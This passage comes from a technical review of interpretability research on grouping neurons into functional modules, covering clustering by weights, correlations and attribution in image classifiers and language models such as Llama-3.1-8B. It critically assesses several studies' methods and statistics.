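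This plausibly explains the experiment, but it is an inference from the equations that Lange and colleagues did not test. Inputs that activate both neurons change upstream and downstream similarity in the same direction, which fits the slight rise in agreement with training. Inputs that activate only one neuron can make the two similarities diverge, and the random differences from initialization also remain. Measuring how much each factor matters would require tracking both tables during training.

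One observation doesn't fit the linear explanation very well. If leftover initial differences were the main cause, strong weight decay should make the families agree more. Lange and colleagues report some agreement between the families under a strong L1 penalty, but they don't report any for weight decay.

The small number of outputs probably also contributes to the disagreement. A digit classifier has only ten, so the outgoing weights of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer can point in at most ten independent directions. Some neurons that respond to quite different strokes are therefore bound to have similar effects. A language model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary, so this source of disagreement should be weaker there.

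All of this assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones. For ordinary gradient descent on random batches, Marcotte and colleagues show that the expected drift in a conserved quantity is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, provided the gradients stay bounded. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured the drift in small networks, using the difference between the squared weights of successive layers. The drift grew as the learning rate to the power of 1.1 to 1.6, so a learning rate ten times smaller would reduce it by a factor of about 13 to 40.

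The conservation laws break down more thoroughly under other optimizers. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) reports that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has no conserved quantity under momentum, a common method that carries part of each step over into the next. Marcotte and colleagues tested a simplified version of Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models. They found no conservation laws numerically, even in linear networks with one hidden layer, except when the network has a single input, neuron and output. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect upstream and downstream groups to match in a language model, even in its linear parts.

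### Larger models

There is evidence that what activates a unit in a language model is an unreliable guide to what the unit does. This evidence is about individual features of sparse autoencoders, and most of it comes from steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's internal state to change the text it produces.

Researchers usually choose features for steering whose activation correlates with the desired behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this approach across several tasks and steering methods, and found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Some lower-scoring features worked about as well, and their directions were similar to that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behavior from the model's internal state.

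*Look Before You Steer* (2026) accounts for this problem by selecting features in two steps. It first ranks features by how much more often they are active on prompts for a task than on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. It then forces each one to a fixed strength, measures how much the next-token probabilities change, and discards features that barely change them. In layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of the remaining features still did not reach the steering target at the highest strength tested, compared with 2.7% in layer 20. The gap could partly reflect the general difficulty of steering late in a network, since the required strength grew with depth.

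*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by an output score instead. The score measures how well a feature's actual effect matches the tokens that its direction would promote if it went straight to the output. The researchers generated 50 short texts per feature in two Gemma 2 models and counted how often words related to the feature's concept appeared. Dropping features with low output scores improved the average, including in later layers. As a control, the researchers dropped the same number of random features. This is only indirect evidence of a mismatch between inputs and effects, because the output score compares two downstream measures.

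*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed state. The researchers trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B and matched their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction.

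| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Both directions give the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With tens of thousands of candidates, two unrelated criteria would almost never pick the same partner, so 67% to 85% is high agreement. But there are good reasons not to expect the same of neurons. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so a feature that detects a direction generally has to write that direction back, whereas a neuron in a language model doesn't have to write back what it detects. The decoder direction, like a neuron's outgoing weights, also describes only an immediate effect.

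Choosing the same partner for a feature is a weak form of agreement between the criteria. In one of the paper's examples, both criteria pair a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting. In two of the three examples, the paired features also have the same index number in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement may come from their shared initialization.

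None of these studies clusters neurons by both kinds of similarity and compares the partitions, as Lange and colleagues did. Their largest networks had 512 hidden neurons, and all of them classified digits, a task that may not have meaningful parts. They think upstream and downstream groups could plausibly match better in larger models with more structured tasks. The larger number of outputs is one reason to agree with them. But in a language model, many more contexts lead to the same token, so neurons have more opportunities to have the same effect without ever being active together.

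## Do the groups perform distinct subtasks in image classifiers?

Two groupings can disagree and both be valid, as in the four-neuron network, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether any group performs a recognizable subtask. Hod and colleagues looked for such subtasks in image classifiers in a study released in 2021 and revised in 2022. They disabled groups of neurons to see which abilities the network lost, and searched for images that activate a whole group at once.

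Hod and colleagues reasoned from an ideal case in which a network needs several subtasks to do well, exactly one group of neurons performs each subtask, and each group performs only one. Removing a group should then lower accuracy, because the network loses a subtask it needs. The neurons in a group should also respond to the same features of the input, because they all serve the same subtask. Hod and colleagues call a group important if the network loses a lot of accuracy without it, and coherent if its neurons are consistently associated with the same features.

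They describe coherence and importance as proxies for local specialization, because a group of neurons can have both without being specialized. For example, sixteen copies of one edge detector would be coherent, and possibly important, but detecting a single edge is too simple to count as a meaningful subtask.

### From a network to groups

The study covers a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, both trained on MNIST, and a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained five copies of each. They also used one pretrained copy each of the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18.

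The links in each network's graph came from either the sizes of the weights or squared rank correlations, the two methods described earlier. Between two convolutional channels, the strength of a weight-based link is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights connecting them. Unlike weights, correlations can link any two neurons.

Hod and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, either to the whole network at once or to one layer at a time together with its neighbors. With two kinds of graph and these two scopes, each network has four partitions. Whole-network clustering produced 16 or 32 groups, which often spanned several layers. Because layers at different depths do different things, the researchers split each group by layer and tested the pieces separately. For layer-by-layer clustering, they asked for as many groups in each layer as whole-network clustering had produced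 there. A subtask that runs through five layers would therefore show up in this study only as five separate pieces.

Spectral clustering always returns the requested number of groups, so its output alone doesn't show that the weights contain groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), whose method Hod and colleagues extend, reports that trained networks usually divide more cleanly than randomly initialized ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. The groups can still be heavily interconnected. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) split layers of a CIFAR-10 network into two groups and found that about 0.6 of the squared weight stayed inside the groups, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

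### Measuring importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues made four measurements on each group.

| Measurement | How they computed it | What it is a proxy for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Test accuracy before removing the group minus accuracy after | Importance |
| Class range | Accuracy drop on the worst-affected class minus the drop on the least-affected class | Coherence by class |
| Image score | Sum of the neurons' absolute values before the ReLU, on an image optimized to make that sum large | Coherence by input feature |
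| Output entropy | Uncertainty of the network's prediction on that image | Coherence by class |

The class range distinguishes between groups whose removal causes the same drop in overall accuracy. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on trucks and doesn't change it on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, overall accuracy drops by 3 points and the range is 30. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 3 points on every class, overall accuracy also drops by 3 points, but the range is 0.

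These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because removing any 40 neurons from a layer might hurt performance. So for every group, Hod and colleagues drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and made the same measurements on them. They left out groups with only one neuron and groups that filled a whole layer.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

A group and its 19 random counterparts make 20 in all. If the group has rank r, with 1 for the most important or most coherent, its centered percentile is

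p = (r − 0.5) / 20

and the Fisher statistic for a partition with n groups is

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

A group that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that ranks last adds 0.03. If all 20 ranks are equally likely, the average is 0.98, the value expected by chance. A partition would score 2.54 if about 58% of its groups ranked first and the rest ranked at random, and 1.29 if about 11% ranked first.

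The logarithm makes the statistic much more sensitive to groups near the top than to groups near the bottom. That suits a search for a few specialized groups, but a high score doesn't mean that the typical group is special. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure:

effect measure = average over groups of 2x / (x + μ)

Here x is the group's measurement and μ is the mean for its random counterparts. The value lies between 0 and 2 and is 1 when x equals μ. A value of 1.05 means that x is about 10% above μ.

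The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can support opposite conclusions. Suppose half the groups in a partition do twice as much damage as the random mean and rank first, while the other half do no damage and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, well above chance, but the effect measure is (1.33 + 0)/2 = 0.67, well below 1.

Hod and colleagues explain such cases by saying that the method has found some specialized groups even though the typical group isn't one. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because in this example the groups do exactly as much damage on average as random groups. The effect measure is still below 1 because a group that does double the damage raises it by less than a group that does none lowers it. The measure therefore tends to fall below 1 whenever the measurements vary a lot between groups, so a low value is weak evidence that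 the groups are worse than random.

### What the groups turned out to be

The table gives the Fisher statistics for the accuracy drop and the image score. In each cell, the first number is for clustering the whole network and the second is for clustering layer by layer. Hod and colleagues didn't report image scores for ResNet18 or accuracy drops for VGG-19.

| Network | Accuracy drop, weights | Accuracy drop, correlations | Image score, weights | Image score, correlations |
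|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 2.05 | 1.46 / 1.69 | 1.32 / 1.21 | 1.34 / 1.36 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 1.10 | 1.73 / 1.46 | 1.10 / 1.02 | 1.09 / 1.05 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 1.15 | 1.40 / 1.56 | 1.46 / 1.00 | 2.34 / 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 2.15 | 1.89 / 1.66 | 1.72 / 1.90 | 1.82 / 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 / 2.23 | 1.87 / 2.01 |
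| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 1.29 | 1.30 / 1.31 | – | – |

The evidence for importance is the most consistent. All 20 accuracy scores are above 0.98, 19 of them significantly (the exception is the 1.10). Clustering is more likely than random selection to pick out groups that the network can't easily do without. But the effect measure is clearly above 1 in only five of the 20 cases, four of them in VGG-16. The highest value there is 1.21, which corresponds to about 50% more damage than with random groups.

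Image scores are also mostly above chance, significantly so in 15 of 20 cases. None of the small convolutional network's four partitions gave a significant result.

Coherence by class was rare. The class range was significantly above chance in only two of 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network with weight-based groups (2.12 and 1.27), and the output entropy was significant in at most four. In VGG-16 the class range scored between 0.49 and 0.70, far below chance. Removing one of its groups tends to hurt performance more than removing random neurons does, but the harm is spread more evenly over the classes. This would be expected if a group detects something useful for recognizing most classes, such as a kind of texture. It could also happen if a group simply collects neurons with large weights, since the random groups match it in size and layer but not in connection strength. The class range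 is also a crude measure for the ImageNet networks, because it depends on only the two most extreme of a thousand classes.

### Are weights and correlations equally good?

Hod and colleagues conclude that all four partitioning methods give similar results, which they found somewhat surprising because clustering by weights ignores what the network does when it runs. The individual rows of the table don't support that conclusion. For the accuracy drop, clustering by weights scores higher than clustering by correlations in VGG-16 (2.54 against 1.89) but lower in the small convolutional network (1.29 against 1.73). For the image score in the CIFAR-10 network, clustering by correlations scores higher (2.34 against 1.46), and the gap is larger when the clustering is done layer by layer (2.67 against 1.00).

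Neither clustering by weights nor clustering by correlations is better overall. On accuracy drop, weights score higher in six of ten comparisons, with an average of 1.66 against 1.55. On image score, correlations score higher in six of ten, with an average of 1.74 against 1.49. The gap in average image score comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, because without it both averages are 1.55. The better method therefore depends on the network, and five architectures per measurement are too few to work out why. The VGG-16 comparison also uses only one trained network, so it might not hold for a second copy.

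The image score isn't a neutral judge between the two methods in any case. Take m linear neurons whose weight lists all have length 1, and suppose that every pair has a cosine of c. An image of length 1 can then raise the sum of their activations to at most

√(m + m(m − 1)c)

For 16 neurons, the maximum is 4 if c is 0, 8 if c is 0.2, and 16 if the neurons are copies of one another. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, c is also the correlation between the neurons, so clustering by correlation selects for the groups that will get a high image score. Negative correlations count too, since the method squares them and the image score uses absolute values. Groups formed from weights alone do just as well in VGG-16 and VGG-19, which is more informative. But the clustering method still accounts for some of that success, because neurons with strong links to the same neurons in the previous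 layer should often be excitable together.

Copies of the same neuron probably explain the large lead for correlations in the CIFAR-10 network. The researchers trained that network with weight decay and with dropout, which favors copies. A cluster of copies gets a very high image score. It can also look important, because removing it deletes every copy of a feature, while removing a random group of the same size would probably leave some copies in place.

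Hod and colleagues considered this objection and gave two reasons to think that redundancy doesn't fully explain the results. First, correlation-based groups should contain more copies than weight-based groups, yet they don't reliably score higher. This argument is reasonable for the accuracy drop, but the CIFAR-10 image scores clearly contradict it. Second, CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight decay should have fewer copies, yet their groups often still appeared important and coherent.

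The numbers behind this second argument probably include a copying error. For the networks without dropout, the table of accuracy results and the table of image results contain the same eight Fisher statistics, digit for digit, which two different experiments wouldn't produce. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter based on the study, repeats the duplicated figures.

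The numbers are still somewhat useful under either reading. If they are accuracy results, groups stay important without dropout, at 1.27 for weights and 1.48 for correlations with whole-network clustering. If they are image scores, the score for correlations fell from 2.34 to 1.48 when the researchers removed dropout and weight decay, so copies probably account for much of the original lead.

The results depend less on the number of groups. With 8, 12 or 16 groups in the CIFAR-10 network, whole-network clustering by correlations gets image scores of 2.61, 2.60 and 2.34, and clustering by weights gets 1.87, 1.59 and 1.46.

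### What jobs might the groups do?

These statistics don't identify the subtask that any group performs. The study comes closest to identifying subtasks in an experiment where the right division of labor is partly known. Hod and colleagues trained networks to take an image of two narrow MNIST digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum. We would expect a network to process the left and right digits separately before combining them. Almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and they did so more selectively than random groups.

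Reading one half of the image is a comprehensible subtask, but an easy one to find. First-layer neurons connect directly to pixels, so those that read the left half connect most strongly to the same pixels. Any method that groups neurons by shared inputs should find them. The experiment doesn't show whether clustering would also find the groups that add the digits, where location no longer helps.

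The same research group has drawn conclusions of varying strength from this work. In the workshop paper *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) wrote that image classifiers are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Two years later, Filan wrote more cautiously in a thesis that the groups are coherent in the sense that they are easier to activate jointly, but that their exact role is still unclear. Filan also counts the lack of class-specific groups as a negative result. If neurons detect features that people would recognize, some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others, and one would expect removing a group to show this.

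The cautious interpretation fits the data better. The image score measures whether a group's neurons are easier to activate jointly, and concluding that the group performs a subtask requires a further inference.

Golechha and colleagues divided layers of CIFAR-10 networks into four groups, switched groups on and off, and found that groups specialize in particular classes. In a network trained to keep its groups separate, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. They also found class specialization in an ordinary network. Their groups were equal blocks of adjacent neurons, chosen arbitrarily. If they used the same kind of blocks in the ordinary network, as seems likely, then an arbitrary quarter of a layer can already look specialized. These results need not contradict the finding about classes, because Hod and colleagues asked whether clusters are *more* class-specific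 than random groups, and the answer can be no even if every group favors some classes.

### Subtasks that clustering could have missed

The networks may also have class-specific parts that don't consist of whole neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations, where removing one part of a network impairs task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common. In networks with the tanh activation function, dividing up the neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and optimizing the assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. Removing weighted combinations of neurons instead gave a score of 0.37 when the combinations had to be at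 right angles to one another and 0.47 without that restriction.

The activation function made a large difference. In networks with softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, dividing up the neurons already gave a score of 0.59. The tanh result may not apply to the image classifiers that Hod and colleagues clustered, because those use ReLUs.

Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in pretrained vision models, although the same neurons carry both. This evidence is weaker because they checked the separation by retrieving similar images, not by removing anything. In all their experiments they specified which two functions to separate, whereas clustering has the harder task of finding the functions unaided.

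Hod and colleagues also did not try grouping neurons by downstream gradients. Their weight graph reflects downstream similarity only in neurons' immediate effects. Upstream and downstream partitions agreed little in Lange and colleagues' digit classifiers, so the results for weights and correlations are a poor guide to what downstream groups would look like.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, provide some evidence on this question, although they selected individual weights rather than neurons. They trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, such as a + b and a², each with its own outputs. In one version, the inputs were pairs of MNIST digits. They silenced each weight in turn and, for each rule, marked the quarter of weights in every layer that had the largest effect on that rule's outputs. When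 they silenced all weights except those marked for one rule, the network still did well on that rule but worse on the others.

This worked best in networks trained with an L1 penalty. Without the penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved their rule. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how strongly the selected weights' influence concentrates on single rules was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. Selection by measured effect can therefore find task-specific parts, at least in networks whose training favors them. However, the experiment is much easier than clustering because the researchers knew the five tasks beforehand. Part of the specialization is also built in, since every weight into an output serves only that output's rule. The researchers also didn't compare these parts with groups based on inputs or correlations.

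### From image classifiers to transformers

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) asked a related question about two much larger networks, both transformers: the image classifier ViT-Base and the language model Mistral 7B. They clustered neurons by one method, selected neurons for particular topics by another, and checked whether the selected neurons fell into few clusters.

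For the clusters, they applied k-means to the neurons' incoming weights within each layer and forced all clusters to be the same size. This gave 96 clusters per layer in ViT and 128 in Mistral. For the selection, they compared each neuron's average absolute activation on one class of images, or one kind of text, with its average on a broad reference dataset. They chose the neurons that stood out most. (The formula in the paper has the ratio upside down, which would choose the least specific neurons. This is probably a misprint, because removing the chosen neurons does hurt the target class.)

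The number of neurons selected depended on how much damage removing them caused. In Mistral, the aim was to lower next-word accuracy on the target texts by 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. In ViT, with targets of 50% and 80%, it took 12.5% per class. The classes were the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as fish or insects.

The selected neurons were fairly specific. Removing those for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, cut Mistral's accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to 65% of its original level, but left its accuracy on professional law questions at 98%. In ViT, removing neurons for one class of animals tended to lower accuracy on similar animals too, and the damage was much less selective at the 80% target. Some results were odd. For example, removing the neurons for philosophy papers left accuracy on those papers at 78% of its original level,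 but cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%.

To compare the selected neurons with the clusters, Pochinkov and colleagues counted the selected neurons in each cluster, sorted the clusters from most to fewest, and plotted the running total. The area under this curve is 1 if one cluster holds all the selected neurons and 0.5 if they are spread evenly. But chance alone produces some unevenness. A ViT cluster has 32 neurons and should contain about four selected neurons on average, but some clusters will have seven and others one. Picking neurons at random would therefore give an area of roughly 0.63.

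The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained models than in randomly initialized copies of them, which served as controls. In ViT, the match between clusters and classes was strongest in the early layers, and in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle.

Classes that shared many selected neurons in the trained model often shared many in the untrained one too. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the specialization exists before training, in line with the idea that a random network contains useful parts for training to refine. A simpler explanation is that the overlap reflects the data rather than a function of the neurons. Similar pictures excite the same neurons in any network, even one that can't classify anything, and pictures of fish and of aquatic mammals both contain a lot of blue.

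The same concern applies, less strongly, to the match with the clusters. Incoming weights and activations are both upstream criteria, so we should expect some match. The trained models match the clusters more closely than the untrained ones do, so training must add something. But Pochinkov and colleagues removed only the neurons they had selected by topic, never a whole cluster, so the experiment doesn't show what either model would lose without one.

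## Which grouping finds causally important groups in a language model?

Finding out what a model loses without a group of neurons requires removing the whole group. Shilov and colleagues did this for thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, without deciding beforehand which functions to look for. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part, which contains the neurons.

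They began by scoring every neuron on every prompt. At the last position of the text, where the model predicts the next token, the score is

attribution = | activation × gradient of log p |

where p is the probability of the token the model ranks first. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so a prompt contributes 150 neurons out of about 430,000. As a check on the score, they looked for 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution on addition prompts included 17 of them.

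Next, they counted how often two neurons made the top-five lists on the same prompt, over ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They turned the counts into z-scores and linked two neurons if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8. For example, two neurons that each make the list on 10,000 prompts would share about 10 by chance and need about 36 for a link. The five-prompt minimum matters for neurons that rarely make the list, because two neurons that each make it on 100 prompts get a z-score of about 32 from a single shared prompt.

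This criterion groups two neurons if they influence predictions on the same prompts. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that raises the top token's probability can be grouped with one that lowers it. It would never link the two closing-parenthesis neurons from earlier, one for code and one for prose.

Shilov and colleagues found the groups with Leiden, a standard community detection algorithm. It scored each pair of neurons inside a group as the pair's z-score minus a fixed threshold. They ran it with six thresholds, pooled the results, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

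### Necessity and sufficiency

Shilov and colleagues then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They measured the change in the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model gives token k the probability pₖ and the altered model gives it qₖ, then

KL divergence = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical. If the intact model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability falls to 82%, and 0.7 means it falls to 50%.

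A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

Layer necessity excludes layers that contribute nothing to a prediction. Any group would look sufficient in such a layer, because removing nearly all the layer's neurons does no harm.

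Sufficiency here is weaker than the word suggests. Attention and the neurons in all the other layers keep working, so a group can count as sufficient by accounting for the contribution of a single layer. The researchers also tried every run of consecutive entries in the group's list of layers, which gives it several chances to pass on each prompt. A group spread over ten layers has 55 such runs.

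### Six neurons that follow "an"

The group that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". Because these prompts include only cases where the group passed, they don't show how often it matters when the article appears. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the group's six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", drawn whether or not the group had passed on them.

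| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing the group changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an". Predictions hardly changed on a few prompts, mostly common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model presumably has other ways to predict the word.

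Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016 neurons in their layers. This is probably because some of the other neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and the larger removal also takes them out.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers removed the other neurons in those layers, again except the "always on" ones, and tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts where the full group passes.

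| Group neurons kept, by layer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, but the group still works without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. But in a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

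Gradient-based attribution can miss redundant neurons, as in the earlier example of two neurons whose summed output has a ceiling. The method found the "an" neurons anyway, perhaps because it compares each neuron only with others in its own layer, where even a small attribution can rank in the top five.

### How much of the model the groups cover

At least one group explains at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a group has to explain at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. With groups restricted to 16 neurons, coverage for at least one layer is 6.7%.

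The rest of the network is still running, so these figures don't mean that the groups produce a tenth of the model's predictions by themselves. Small groups may also matter for the other 90%, because the method can miss them. No group can pass on a prompt unless removing at least one of the tested sets of layers changes the prediction enough. The method also covers only the last position, so it misses neurons that act earlier in the text. A mechanism that appears in too few of the discovery prompts won't produce a group either.

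The groups that pass mostly handle small, local tasks. Shilov and colleagues had another language model classify 5,281 of them by comparing predictions with and without each group. Of these, 42.3% complete common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% suppress or promote particular tokens regardless of context. Only 2.9% handle grammar, but they account for 15.3% of the prompts explained by any classified group. Another 3.7% handle retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic.

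Removing one of these computational groups, which has 42 neurons, changes the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from the correct 47 to 43. The percentages are only a rough guide because, as the researchers say, labels from a language model may be inaccurate or too broad.

### Choosing neurons by activity or by influence

In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues replaced only the score that selects each layer's top five neurons. The table shows how many of 852,263 prompts the first 10,000 groups explained.

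| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
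| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The experiment doesn't test whether grouping neurons by shared effects beats grouping them by co-activation. The score only determines which neurons enter the graph. Every run then links neurons by how often they appear together in the top-five lists. No run measures the correlation between two neurons' activations or whether their effects point in the same direction.

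The test also favors gradients because it measures the effect of setting activations to zero, which activation × gradient estimates. Removing a very active neuron can have no effect on the next token. Removing a neuron with a large gradient but an activation near zero also has no effect, which probably explains why the gradient alone does worse than the product.

Standardizing each neuron's activation doesn't improve ranking by activation, even though it should largely prevent the ranking from selecting the same few hyperactive neurons on every prompt. Repeated selection of those neurons therefore can't be the main problem.

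The researchers made the baseline by taking groups that had explained at least one prompt and swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore still consist of neurons that the gradient had selected, and they have the same sizes and layers as the originals. They occasionally pass, probably because one strong neuron can account for a single layer, whichever neurons are grouped with it.

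The gap between 9.94% and 2.91% is good evidence that it matters which neurons are grouped together, because the neurons are the same in both cases. The similar results for shuffled groups and activation-based groups are harder to interpret. Activation-based groups start with less influential neurons, so grouping by activation might still help. Testing this would require shuffling the activation-based groups too, which Shilov and colleagues didn't do.

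*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), a study of image classifiers, comes closer to a direct comparison. It trained sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer's activations and on its neurons' contributions to the output. Removing components learned from contributions harmed the intended class more selectively than removing those learned from activations. In the late layers, the most active features tended to count against the correct class. But this test also measures effects on the output, so it favors contributions.

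### Co-activation groups that fail when removed

Grouping by co-activation can sometimes find important parts of a language model. Xu (2026) grouped attention heads, the units that determine which positions a layer reads from, in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded the largest attention weight a head gave to any position and marked the head as "on" when that weight exceeded the head's own median. Xu then used a model that predicts each head's state from all the others to set the strength of the link between each pair of heads. After spectral clustering, Xu removed one group per test and compared the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of heads of the same size.

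In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the groups passed on both artificial sequences and natural text. For Pythia on natural text, the size of the effect depended heavily on the measure. Removing the group lowered the correct token's score by 52.5 standard deviations more than removing random heads did, but raised the loss by only 1.95 standard deviations more. Xu interprets this as a sign that later parts of the model partly make up for the missing heads. The standard deviations are very uncertain because they come from only five random sets.

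One of the four successes is weak for a different reason. Removing five heads from OLMo's first layer raised the loss on artificial sequences from 9.47 to 11.33, but the intact model could barely do the task and was right only 1% of the time.

The same approach failed in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu first sorted the examples by the blocks they used and then clustered the heads within each set. The clusters matched known head types about three standard deviations better than chance, but removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions. Xu points out that heads can be active together because they respond to the same input, even if their contributions are redundant. They might also all add a similar bias that the rest of the model has to cancel.

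Even the successes don't depend on co-activation alone. Xu used existing head labels to choose the number of clusters and to pick the group to test, preferring groups whose heads shared a label. The tests also measure only whether a group is necessary.

### Requiring similar inputs and similar outputs

Shilov and colleagues' links don't require two neurons to respond to the same words or to promote the same answers. *ADAG* requires both, but only among neurons that already matter for a task. It builds on Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study of how few neurons a model needs to match verbs to their subjects. They used two measures:

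faithfulness = (m with only the selected neurons − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the selected neurons − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and m₀ is the value of m when all the neurons are ablated. Ablated neurons are set to their average activations rather than to zero. A perfect selection has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which correspond to sufficiency and necessity. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to both. This is a stricter kind of sufficiency than accounting for one layer, but the task is much narrower, with four sentence templates.

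Such a selection says which neurons matter but not which ones do the same job. For that, *ADAG* combines the two cosines described earlier. With a for the cosine between two neurons' input lists (how much each input token drives them), c for the cosine between their output lists (what they contribute to the top output scores), and negative values set to 0,

similarity = average over shared prompts of 2ac / (a + c)

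The table compares this harmonic mean with two versions of the ordinary average for three made-up pairs of neurons. One version sets negative averages to 0, and the other rescales the average from [−1, 1] to [0, 1].

| Pair | Input cosine | Output cosine | Harmonic mean | Average, negatives set to 0 | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately alike on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
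| Similar inputs, different effects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Similar inputs, opposing effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Both averages give the top two pairs equal similarity scores, although the second pair has little in common on the output side. The rescaled average even gives the opposing pair a fairly high score.

Arora and colleagues compared these options on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They also tried standard clustering methods, such as k-means, on the two lists joined end to end. These are the results with 16 groups:

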